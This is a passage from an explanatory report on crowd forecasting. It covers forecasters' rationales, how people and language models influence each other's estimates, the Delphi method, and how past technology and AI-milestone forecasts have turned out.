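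They then tried to identify good forecasters from each person's first comment alone. Of the 100 people the most successful program ranked highest, 67 were in the more accurate half of forecasters. When people were ranked by the Brier score of their first forecast instead, 62 of the top 100 were. Unlike the Brier score, the program can be used before the outcome is known. But a single score is a weak benchmark, because luck has so much influence on one question.

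Some features of forecasters' writing are linked to accuracy in one setting but not in another. Zong and colleagues also analysed about 16,000 notes in which 19 financial analysts forecast companies' earnings. They compared accurate and inaccurate forecasts by the same analyst and found fewer uncertain statements in the accurate ones. A good forecaster may express more doubt than other people and still be right more often when feeling sure. An organiser who gave more weight to cautious comments could therefore favour better forecasters but also their less accurate forecasts.

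Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for two habits of reasoning in forecasts from IARPA tournaments. One was using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is a starting point for estimating how often they happen. The second habit was dialectical complexity, or weighing conflicting views.

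Karvetski and colleagues measured both by computer. They used 27,507 rationales from 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, and 69,263 from the Good Judgment Project's forecasters in the earlier one. The table gives the correlations with accuracy:

| Feature of the rationales | Online workers, 2019 | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
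| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did, but neither predicted it strongly. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy between people, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 percent. The Good Judgment Project's data mixed untrained people working alone with teams of superforecasters. In the last season, the superforecasters wrote an average of 83 words per rationale, and the untrained solo forecasters wrote 28. Some of the correlation may come from differences in selection, training and teamwork.

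Forecasters' own accounts of their reasoning were less informative about their accuracy than the text. In the last season, forecasters could tick a box to report that they had used a comparison class. Ticking it correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the computer's measure.

Copying the style of good forecasters may not make people forecast better. Chang and colleagues found that, within each of the three groups, people who reported using the training guidelines were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them had the least accurate average forecast. In Karvetski and colleagues' data from the same season, trained people working alone wrote 46 words per rationale and those judged on process wrote 62, but the two groups had almost the same average accuracy. If organisers announced that they would favour forecasters who mention past cases, people could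 mention them without thinking harder about them, and such mentions would become a worse guide to accuracy.

Neither text analysis shows whether rationales help predict a forecaster's accuracy when a good record of past accuracy is already available. Zong and colleagues compared the text with a single score, and Karvetski and colleagues compared its features with word count. Researchers could test this by predicting people's accuracy in one season from their scores in the previous season, then checking whether adding the text improves the prediction.

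### How LEAP uses its rationales

LEAP's organisers have used rationales mainly to understand why forecasters disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of rationales to describe what participants expect to speed up or slow down AI progress. They present this as a qualitative complement to the numerical forecasts. Many of the forecasts were about 2030 or 2040, so it was too early to check which reasons tended to accompany accurate forecasts.

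The experts wrote just over a quarter of those words, averaging 92 words per rationale. A quarter of their rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 47 percent of the superforecasters'. Length is only weakly related to accuracy, so this difference is a poor reason to trust one group more than the other.

Reasons can also show which question people thought they were answering. In the ESPAI, for example, if each respondent explained their forecast in a sentence, that would help researchers count how many gave a date for when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be feasible. The explanations would be useful even if writing them changed no forecasts.

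### Who still answers

Giving reasons takes time. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, longer than most people would spend on a survey from a stranger. In general, survey respondents skip questions that need a written answer more often than questions they can answer with a click or a number.

When comments are optional, most forecasts come without a usable one, so findings about good rationales describe only the minority of forecasters who write them. Zong and colleagues started with 426,909 forecasts from 23,530 people on Good Judgment Open, where comments were optional. They kept only 55,099 forecasts, or 13 percent, after removing those whose comments were missing, very short, mostly quotation or not in English, and people with fewer than five usable comments. Karvetski and colleagues had a similar problem with the first season of the Good Judgment Project. Of roughly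 200 untrained people working alone, only 14 had written at least ten words on at least ten questions.

The accountability tournament gives some evidence on whether more forecasters drop out when writing counts for more. Among people working alone, 86 percent of those judged on results stayed, compared with 78 percent of those judged on process. In teams, the figures were 85 and 81 percent. For solo and team forecasters combined, they were about 85 and 80 percent, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. However, the people who left may have disliked the grading rather than the writing. All the participants had also signed up for a tournament lasting many months, so they were probably more patient than people who receive a one-off survey.

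Losing respondents makes a crowd forecast less precise, but losing more people from one side is a greater danger. Suppose 300 people answer a survey without a comment box. Half give an event an 80 percent chance by 2040 and half give it 20 percent, so the average is 50 percent. If a compulsory comment drives away 30 of the people who expect the event and 60 of those who doubt it, the average rises to 54 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Making the comment optional reduces this risk, but readers will see reasons only from people willing to write them.

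None of these experiments randomly varied whether people were invited to give reasons for a forecast of a future date. Koriat and colleagues used quiz questions, Herzog and Hertwig used the dates of past events, and Chang and colleagues varied how forecasters were judged.

An organiser could run such a test within an ordinary survey by collecting everyone's date on the first page. The second page would show randomly chosen groups no comment box, an optional one or a compulsory one, then let everyone revise their date. The revisions would show whether writing reasons had changed forecasts. The first-page dates of those who quit would show whether the compulsory box had driven away people who expected the event unusually early or late.

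## What happens when forecasters see each other's reasons

Suppose an event starts with a 50 percent chance, and three people study it separately and each say 70 percent. If each of them found different evidence, multiplying the odds as in the extremizing example gives a combined probability of about 93 percent. If all three read the same report, the combined probability is still 70 percent. No formula can distinguish these cases from the forecasts alone, but people who see the forecasters' reasons can, provided the forecasters mention what they have read.

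This is the main argument for letting forecasters see each other's reasons. The main argument against it is that people copy the opinions they see, which makes their errors more alike.

### Evidence that partly overlaps

Most real groups are somewhere between the two extremes. In each row of this table, the three people still say 70 percent, and the reports that a person has read are equally strong:

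| What the three people have read | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| One report, read by all three | 70% |
| Three reports, each read by two people | 78% |
| One report read by all three, plus a different one each | 84% |
| Three different reports, one each | 93% |

In both middle rows, any two people share half of their evidence, yet the answers differ. The answer therefore depends on which pieces the forecasters share as well as on how much their evidence typically overlaps.

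Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Experts forecast a yes-or-no event one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. The model makes four main assumptions:

- All the experts begin with the same starting probability.
- Each expert's evidence is made up of separate pieces, and several experts may hold the same piece.
- The experts are equally well informed, the strength of their evidence follows a normal distribution, and any two of them share the same fraction of it, ρ.
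- An expert's reasons show exactly which pieces that expert holds, and everyone who reads them draws the correct conclusion.

Let λ be the logarithm of the factor by which one expert's evidence multiplies the odds. If n experts give only numbers, the best combined forecast has log odds of

starting log odds + (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula adds up all the evidence when there is no overlap and takes the average when the overlap is complete. For three forecasts of 70 percent and a ρ of 0.5, it gives 78 percent. If the experts also give reasons, each new expert can add only the evidence that nobody has mentioned before, so that no evidence is counted twice.

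The table shows how many fully independent experts a group is equivalent to when ρ is 0.3. When experts give reasons, this number also depends on α, which sets how quickly later experts run out of new things to say. In the model, they run out fastest when α is 1.

| Number of experts | Numbers only | With reasons, α = 1 | With reasons, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
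| No limit | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that reasons move the expected forecast further towards the truth than numbers alone do, whenever the overlap is neither zero nor complete. When α is 1, a very large group eventually learns as much from numbers alone, so reasons only speed up its learning. When α is smaller, the advantage of sharing reasons is permanent.

They also prove that experts have no incentive to write reasons. If readers trust an expert's number, the expert earns the same reward with or without an explanation, and the explanation takes work. They propose appointing a supervisor who promises to ignore any forecast that comes without reasons. Each expert's pay depends on how much the report improves the supervisor's own forecast. If the pay covers the effort, experts do best by giving honest forecasts with reasons, as long as everyone else does. For questions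 with no known outcome, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest stopping the process at a random moment and paying experts for moving the forecast towards its final value.

The model leaves out most of what could go wrong in a discussion. Its forecasters never misread an argument, give in to a confident colleague or disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Writing down reasons doesn't change their own beliefs either, although Koriat and colleagues found that listing objections made people less overconfident. The model therefore shows how much reasons could help under ideal conditions, and experiments are needed to measure how much they help real people.

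### Giving everyone the same information first

An organiser could also remove the differences in evidence before anyone makes a forecast. INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser* recommends collecting all the experts' information in a common folder and asking them to forecast from that alone. Any remaining disagreement should then be mostly noise, which averaging reduces. If the experts had separate information, the organiser would instead have to extremize the average and guess by how much.

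The article's example is a consumer-electronics firm, which it calls Leitax. The firm's sales, operations and finance departments had made separate forecasts and shared information through unexplained spreadsheets and hallway conversations. After the firm introduced a common folder, forecast accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent and inventory fell from $55 million to $23 million. But the firm also set up an independent forecasting team and gave more weight to departments with good records, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the folder.

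INSEAD Knowledge warns that experts may not understand information from outside their own field, and that a department could put misleading figures in the folder to make its rivals less accurate. With a crowd of strangers, there is also a risk that the folder contains a mistake, which every forecast will then share and averaging can't remove.

### When people see each other's numbers

The best-known evidence against sharing comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011). They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. They earned money for every answer within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer ones, so they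 gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

Between rounds, the students saw different information depending on the question. For two questions they saw nothing, for two they saw the group's mean, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. Seeing other people's estimates had three effects:

- The estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.
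- The truth moved towards the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this on a scale from 6, when half of the 12 estimates are on each side of the truth, to 0, when all of them are on the same side. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point.
- The students became more confident.

These results are less damaging to the average than the paper's title suggests. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the guesses move closer together and the error of their average stays the same, the individual guesses must have become more accurate on average. The students did learn from each other, but people outside the group could no longer use the spread of the answers to judge how wrong the group might be.

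In a footnote, Lorenz and colleagues add that the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the mean. They combined the estimates with the geometric mean because a few students guessed far too high. For the murder question, the true figure was 198. The geometric mean of the first guesses was 174, but the ordinary mean was 838. Seeing this high mean pulled the low guesses up towards the truth. The improvement was therefore partly luck, and the same feedback would do harm if most guesses were already too high. In a survey about dates, a few very late answers can raise the mean by decades, so showing it to respondents would move most of their answers later, whether or not that made them more accurate.

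Lorenz and colleagues let the students see each other's numbers but never their reasons. A student who saw that the group's mean was far from her own guess therefore couldn't tell whether the others knew something or were guessing too.

### Who influences whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, replied that seeing other people's answers can make a crowd more accurate if nobody has too much influence. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal and then revise their estimates. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, where everyone had the same number of contacts; a centralized network, where one person was connected to everyone else; or a control group with no contacts. Group estimates improved in the decentralized networks, while those in the centralized networks tended to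 move toward the central person's estimate.

An average can improve in this way if people with better first guesses change them less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, with a mean of 130. After seeing the mean, the first person moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 106, and the third moves four fifths of the way, to 136. The new mean is 124. If both had moved by the same fraction, the mean would have stayed at 130. Sharing numbers therefore helps only if people have some idea of how good their own guesses are, and that is easier to judge for calories than for an event nobody has seen before.

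Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that the effect of centralization depends on the first guesses. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. Groups with more centralized influence did better when the first guesses included some extremely high ones, while groups with less centralized influence did better when the guesses were more evenly spread. An earlier theoretical paper, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), had also concluded that the effect of social influence depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

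One person's influence can improve the result even if that person is no better a forecaster than the others. The mean of the five answers of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100 years is 30, which is 15 years too late if the right answer is 15. A randomly chosen person's answer could instead make up a third of the result, with the mean making up the rest. If that person said 5, 10, 15 or 20, the result is between about 22 and 27 years, which is closer to the truth. The result is worse, at about 53 years, only if the person said 100.

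In this example, influence improves the result four times out of five, but the average miss is still 15 years because the fifth case is so bad. Almaatouq and colleagues counted how often a group came closer to the truth, and they point out that another measure could give a different answer. An organiser worried about extreme answers can also take the median, here 15 years, without giving anyone extra influence.

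### Small groups that talk

Both experiments let people exchange numbers but not arguments. In a study published in 2018, Navajas and colleagues tested discussion by asking a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, and finally gave a revised individual answer. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. The combined answers of four groups, 20 people in total, were more accurate than the average of thousands of people who had answered alone.

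This arrangement limits copying because the groups don't talk to each other. If one group follows a confident member to a wrong answer, the other groups can still be right. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites several later studies that found the same benefit.

It's less clear that the arguments themselves cause the improvement. *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean rule of thumb* describes an experiment in which 147 teenagers made an estimate alone, discussed it in a group and then made another estimate alone. For 96 of them, the group's agreed answer was better than their own first estimate. But only 76, just over half, gave a better estimate alone after the discussion than before it. If the discussion had taught them a lot, more of them should have improved. As the title suggests,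 much of the groups' gain may have come from how they combined their numbers.

General-knowledge questions also suit discussion unusually well because someone in the group may remember a useful fact, whereas no forecaster can remember facts about 2050. For example, if one person remembers that a building has 80 floors, the group can work out its height from that.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to give people the benefit of each other's reasons without the pressure of a meeting. A typical study has these steps:

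1. The organiser sends everyone on the panel the same question, and they answer separately, usually with reasons.
2. The organiser prepares a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range of the middle half, and adds the reasons without names.
3. The panel members read the summary and answer again. The organiser may ask people whose answers are far from the median to explain them.
4. The organiser repeats the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much, and then reports the average or median of the final round.

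Anonymity gives a junior member's argument as much weight as a famous professor's and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. For this reason, Almaatouq and colleagues treat Delphi as a relatively decentralized form of influence, unlike open discussion, where talkative or stubborn people gain influence. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the method did not come from a theory of how to combine evidence, though its designers expected experts to form better opinions if they exchanged information.

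The content of the summary can affect which forecasters change their minds. Suppose seven engineers are forecasting when a new power station will open. Six say 2034 and one says 2041, because she knows that the local grid can't take a new connection before then. If the summary gives only the median and the range, she is the most likely to change her forecast, which would make the panel more united but less accurate. If it includes her reason, the other six should move towards her date.

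Experiments give this idea some support. In 1974, Best reported that on one of two questions, a Delphi group that saw reasons as well as the median and range was significantly more accurate than one that saw only the numbers. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared people who simply answered again, people who saw a statistical summary and people who saw reasons. Those who saw reasons were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy.

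Similarly, the readers in Chang and colleagues' experiment rarely changed a forecast, but usually improved it when they did. People who read others' reasons therefore seem to be selective about when they revise, whereas people who see only a summary of the forecasts have little information except how far theirs is from the rest. Agreement in the last round of a Delphi study is weak evidence that the panel is right, because an organiser can produce agreement by showing panellists only the numbers.

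Reasons may also help people who already have the same information. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites two studies in which discussion improved experts' calibration even though they had all received the same background material. The model of overlapping evidence can't explain this, because it assumes that everybody draws the right conclusion from what they know, but real experts make mistakes, and a colleague's reasons may reveal them.

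### Months of argument in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave people much longer to exchange reasons. Participants could earn money for writing rationales that persuaded others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction, compared with 9 percent and 1 percent for the median superforecaster.

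Several participants offered explanations in the discussion below the announcement. One said he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls to find out where people really disagreed. Another, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, had spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast, which was about pandemics. Replies to that participant's notes often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory, and many of the other participants' notes seemed hastily written. A third thought strong team identities might have made people stubborn.

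Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (about 51 percent versus 19 percent), so superforecasters had fewer experts left to argue with. One reader suggested that the experts who joined such an unusual project were more open to unusual ideas than other experts, which might explain some of the original disagreement.

These explanations come from a handful of people, and most concern problems with the format. But a better format might not have settled the disagreement, because exchanging evidence only does that if people agree on what the evidence means. The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed about what such developments would mean for human survival, and especially about how far to trust a detailed argument over the record of similar predictions.

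The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a smaller group of people who disagreed about AI and gave them many more hours to discuss it. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. This small change doesn't prove that either side was closed-minded, because people who have already considered the other side's arguments have no reason to change their forecasts when they hear them again. The outcome is also unknown, so nobody can say whether larger changes would have made the forecasts better.

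### Language models that read each other's forecasts

Language models let researchers repeat such experiments cheaply and control who sees what. Schneider and Schramm used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Working in groups of three, models forecast each question separately, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Some groups consisted of three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and others of three copies of the same model. In some groups, each model received different background information.

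The score was log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, so lower is better:

| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
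| Same model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is about 4 percent, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6 to 61.8 percent. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having run four tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, so even this result is tentative.

The researchers had expected sharing to help most when the models held different information. But the extra information did not make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, so they had little of value to share. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether reasons help by revealing which evidence overlaps. The models also saw each other's forecasts and reasoning together, so the benefit of the reasoning alone is unknown.

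Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three smaller models exchange messages of about seven words until they agreed, for up to ten rounds. In one test, the models estimated the number of discs in a jar from 14 photographs. Seeing the other models' numbers made the estimates more accurate, and discussion improved them further. Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, which used people, did not compare seeing others' numbers with discussion.

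In another test, the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches were played. The average of four groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the 12 separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 cases. The group average was also statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from Polymarket prices, even though the models had no access to recent news. However, the favourites won 35 of the 44, so a forecaster could do well without knowing much.

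As in Schneider and Schramm's study, discussion between copies of one model didn't help in the two tests that tried it. Copies share their training, so they probably make the same mistakes and find each other's arguments convincing for the same reasons. Even with discussion, the mixed groups did worse than Google's model alone in the jar and World Cup tests. They did better than it at judging scientific papers, where Anthropic's model was best. A mixed group would still have been a good choice for someone who didn't know in advance which model would be best for a task.

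### What a reader gains from reasons

Reasons are also useful to people who only read the forecast. Critics of crowd forecasting, some of them forecasters themselves, complain that platforms and tournaments publish a probability and leave out most of the thinking behind it. In March 2024, for example, Good Judgment published a forecast by 50 superforecasters about the origin of Covid-19. It reported that they had used base rates (how often similar events had happened before), but not what those base rates were. Ten of the 50 disagreed with the majority, and readers could not tell which side had the better argument.

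The critics want forecasters to publish their sources, their base rates and, where possible, an explicit model. For a power station, a simple model might allow two years for design, three for licensing and six for construction. A reader who learns that licensing now takes five years can add two years to the forecast. If the forecasters publish only the date 2037, the reader has to wait for them to update it and can't tell whether they already knew about the longer licensing time.

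Tournaments discourage this kind of explanation because they need dozens of questions to tell skill from luck, so forecasters do best by spending a little time on each one. Someone who spends half a day building a model for one question may improve that score slightly while neglecting thirty others. Taking the median of the answers also separates the date from the reasons behind it. If half the crowd expects a delay because of licensing and the other half because of money, the published date may follow from neither argument. Metaculus has tried to help readers with AI-written summaries of forecasters' comments, but summarizing many short comments doesn't produce a model.

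Defenders of plain numbers can reply that many readers don't need an explanation. A company deciding whether to insure a shipment against a port strike needs to know whether the chance is 5 or 30 percent. If the forecasters have been well calibrated on hundreds of similar questions, that record is a better reason to trust them than a well-written argument. Prediction markets work this way, since traders earn money for being right without having to explain themselves. An explicit model can also make a poor guess look rigorous.

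This reply works best for questions that resolve quickly and resemble earlier ones. There is no such record for a date several decades away, and persuasiveness is a poor substitute, since the most persuasive group in Chang and colleagues' experiment produced the least accurate crowd forecast. But readers can check specific claims in the reasons, such as how long licensing has taken in the past, without waiting for the event.

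## How past crowd forecasts of dates have turned out

If a panel in 2020 gave each of ten milestones a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and two arrived, its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. But a reader who looked up only those two, because they made the news, would find that the panel had thought both unlikely. The panel's Brier score on those two would be 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The other eight would score 0.04 each, bringing the average for all ten down to 0.16, which is the score a forecaster should expect when correctly giving events a 20 percent chance.

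Reviewers who score only the forecasts whose year has passed can wrongly conclude that people always guess too early. Suppose that in 2010 five people predicted an event for 2015, 2020, 2025, 2040 and 2060, and that it still hasn't happened at the end of 2026. The first three guessed too early, and nobody can judge the other two yet. If the event happens in 2035, those two will have guessed too late.

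A reviewer can avoid both mistakes by choosing a cut-off date before looking at the outcomes, then scoring the probability each forecast gave of its event happening by that date, including forecasts for events that haven't happened. This requires probability distributions over dates, which old technology forecasts rarely include, so reviewers have mostly had to count how many of the predicted events happened.

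The 2016 ESPAI produced a combined distribution, which Grace and colleagues report gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2025. HLMI had not arrived by then, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. That is a good score, but a forecaster who had said 1 percent would have scored slightly better, and a single event can't show which of the two was better calibrated.

### The RAND study of 1964 and later technology forecasts

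The best-known early crowd forecast of dates is in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), 82 experts in various fields used the Delphi method to forecast medical advances, outposts in space, artificial intelligence and weather control. The article reports that many of the predictions came true and mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives.

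Saying that many predictions came true doesn't show how many failed or whether the successes came on time. Some of the successes were easy to predict. An oral contraceptive, for example, had been on sale in the United States since 1960, four years before the study. Other dates were badly wrong, such as the panels' median forecasts, which put both a crewed landing on Mars and controlled fusion power in the 1980s.

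Early practitioners did not claim much accuracy for Delphi studies. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 defence of the practice, conceded that long-term forecasts are often inaccurate. It argued that people should judge them by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from uncertainty that more work could remove. Making that distinction may be a good reason to carry out a Delphi study, but it does not make the forecast dates more credible.

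Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did count the failures in another set of forecasts from the 1960s. In their book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these opinions. Open Philanthropy found that about 45 percent of the forecasts came true. If Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would happen, they were far too confident.

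Open Philanthropy's review gives reasons for caution about this conclusion. The book is unclear about how far Kahn and Wiener were trying to forecast, and many items were so vague that the judges struggled to mark them. Nobody knows how surprising each item would have seemed to informed people at the time, so the 45 percent can't be compared with what a careful reader of the day would have achieved. Kahn and Wiener also wrote the list together, so it benefited little from averaging separate opinions.

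More recent long-range forecasts appear to have done better, though the scoring was more generous. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* examined forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020. Expert assessors gave them an average accuracy of 0.76, and forecasts about information technologies did significantly better than those about physical ones. The assessment also found that 89 percent of the forecasts named research directions that had "materialized or remain promising". This second figure includes technologies that had not yet arrived, so it is evidence that the forecasters chose sensible subjects, but not that they got the dates right.

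The main evidence on how method and horizon affect accuracy is a statistical comparison of many forecasts, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Of the nine features of technology forecasts it examined, only two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones.

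Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. They also found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. If that holds elsewhere, readers can't correct technology forecasts in general by adding or subtracting a few years.

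These results do not prove that switching to a quantitative method would improve a given forecast. People tend to extrapolate trends when they have years of measurements of a quantity, such as the price of a component, and such quantities may be easier to forecast by any method. Expert panels more often get questions for which no such data exist.

### Published predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third of them predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and that both looked like earlier predictions that had failed. Other writers took this as evidence that experts know nothing useful about when AI will arrive.

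Comparing new predictions with failed ones repeats the second scoring mistake in another form. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, only predictions with early dates could have failed. A 1970 prediction of "20 years from now" had failed by 1990, but a 1970 prediction of "80 years from now" has not yet failed. The resemblance between new predictions and failed ones is therefore a reason to be wary of people who say 20 years, but it doesn't show that people in general guess too early.

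The finding about experts came from an error. In 2016 AI Impacts published *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, which pointed out that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to compare experts with non-experts recorded the kind of argument supporting each prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. The public data did not classify the people themselves as experts or non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. AI Impacts sorted the same predictions by occupation and found that researchers working on general AI gave substantially earlier dates than other AI researchers.

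That difference still doesn't show which group is more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon may choose to work on it. They may also be more likely to publish a date, so a collection of published predictions is a poor substitute for a survey, in which the organiser chooses whom to ask.

### The ESPAI milestones in late 2026

The 2023 ESPAI asked about 39 narrower tasks as well as HLMI, and some of these can now be checked. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the labs with the most resources could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This makes it easier to confirm that a task is feasible than that it isn't. Once somebody has built a system that does the task, it is clearly feasible, and may have been for up to a year before the demonstration. If no such system exists, the labs may not have tried to build one,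 so a judge who marks the task as not yet feasible is forecasting what a lab could do within the next year.

Some tasks in the 2023 survey may have been feasible before it began. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. One was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker played in the main event. Respondents still put this task in the future, so either they did not know about Pluribus or they thought a long tournament was harder.

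The combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of these was to find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, given only a one-sentence description and no further help. The best independent evidence on this task comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final in August 2025, programs working without human help found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and supplied patches for 11. The organisers checked the results. The task was therefore almost certainly feasible within two years of the survey.

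Another of the survey's tasks, building a website that can take payments, was given at least an even chance of being feasible for AI by 2028. In independent tests, AI systems have completed other programming jobs that take a skilled person several hours, so this one is likely to be feasible too. But the survey's wording requires the site to be built from scratch with secure payments and no human input, and success on other programming jobs doesn't show that AI can make the payments secure.

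The six remaining tasks had even-chance dates more than ten years away:

| Task | Wait forecast in 2023 | Even-chance year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 years | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
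| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 years | 2050 |

The survey's machine-learning paper task requires a system to take a one-sentence research question, carry out a study and write it up well enough for a leading conference, all without human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI claims more success in *Research acceleration* (2026), reporting that by its own measurements it has a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Even if this is accurate, work done under human direction doesn't meet the survey's requirement.

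The evidence on mathematics is stronger, but most of it comes from a developer. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone can verify those proofs without relying on OpenAI's word. OpenAI itself warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

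The survey's milestone requires more than a checked proof. The system must prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", choose the theorems itself, and produce ones that top journals would publish. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but only mathematicians can decide whether the theorem is important enough, and reviewing 722 manuscripts takes time. In September, OpenAI also used the same model's work to make a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. If that claim amounts to a solution and mathematicians accept it, the task that researchers expected to take longest will have been feasible more than twenty years before the date by which they gave it a 50% chance.

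According to independent evidence, neither the paper nor the theorems had clearly become feasible by October 2026 under the survey's definition. But that definition only requires that a leading lab could do the task in less than a year, which now looks more likely than not for the theorems. The researchers' median dates of 2042 and 2045 look much too late.

These are also the milestones that somebody would pick in 2026 to show that the forecasters were wrong. A fair test would also include the wiring, the laundry and the five-kilometre race for two-legged robots. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so a reviewer could add up the 39 probabilities for the end of 2026 and compare the total with the number of tasks that independent judges consider feasible. If the probabilities add up to 12, about 12 tasks should be feasible. Most of the tasks depend on the same progress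 in AI, so even a large difference would be little more evidence of error than one wrong forecast. If more tasks were feasible than forecast, however, the error would be in the same direction as in the XPT's forecasts of AI tests, which were also too low.

### How the crowd's dates have moved

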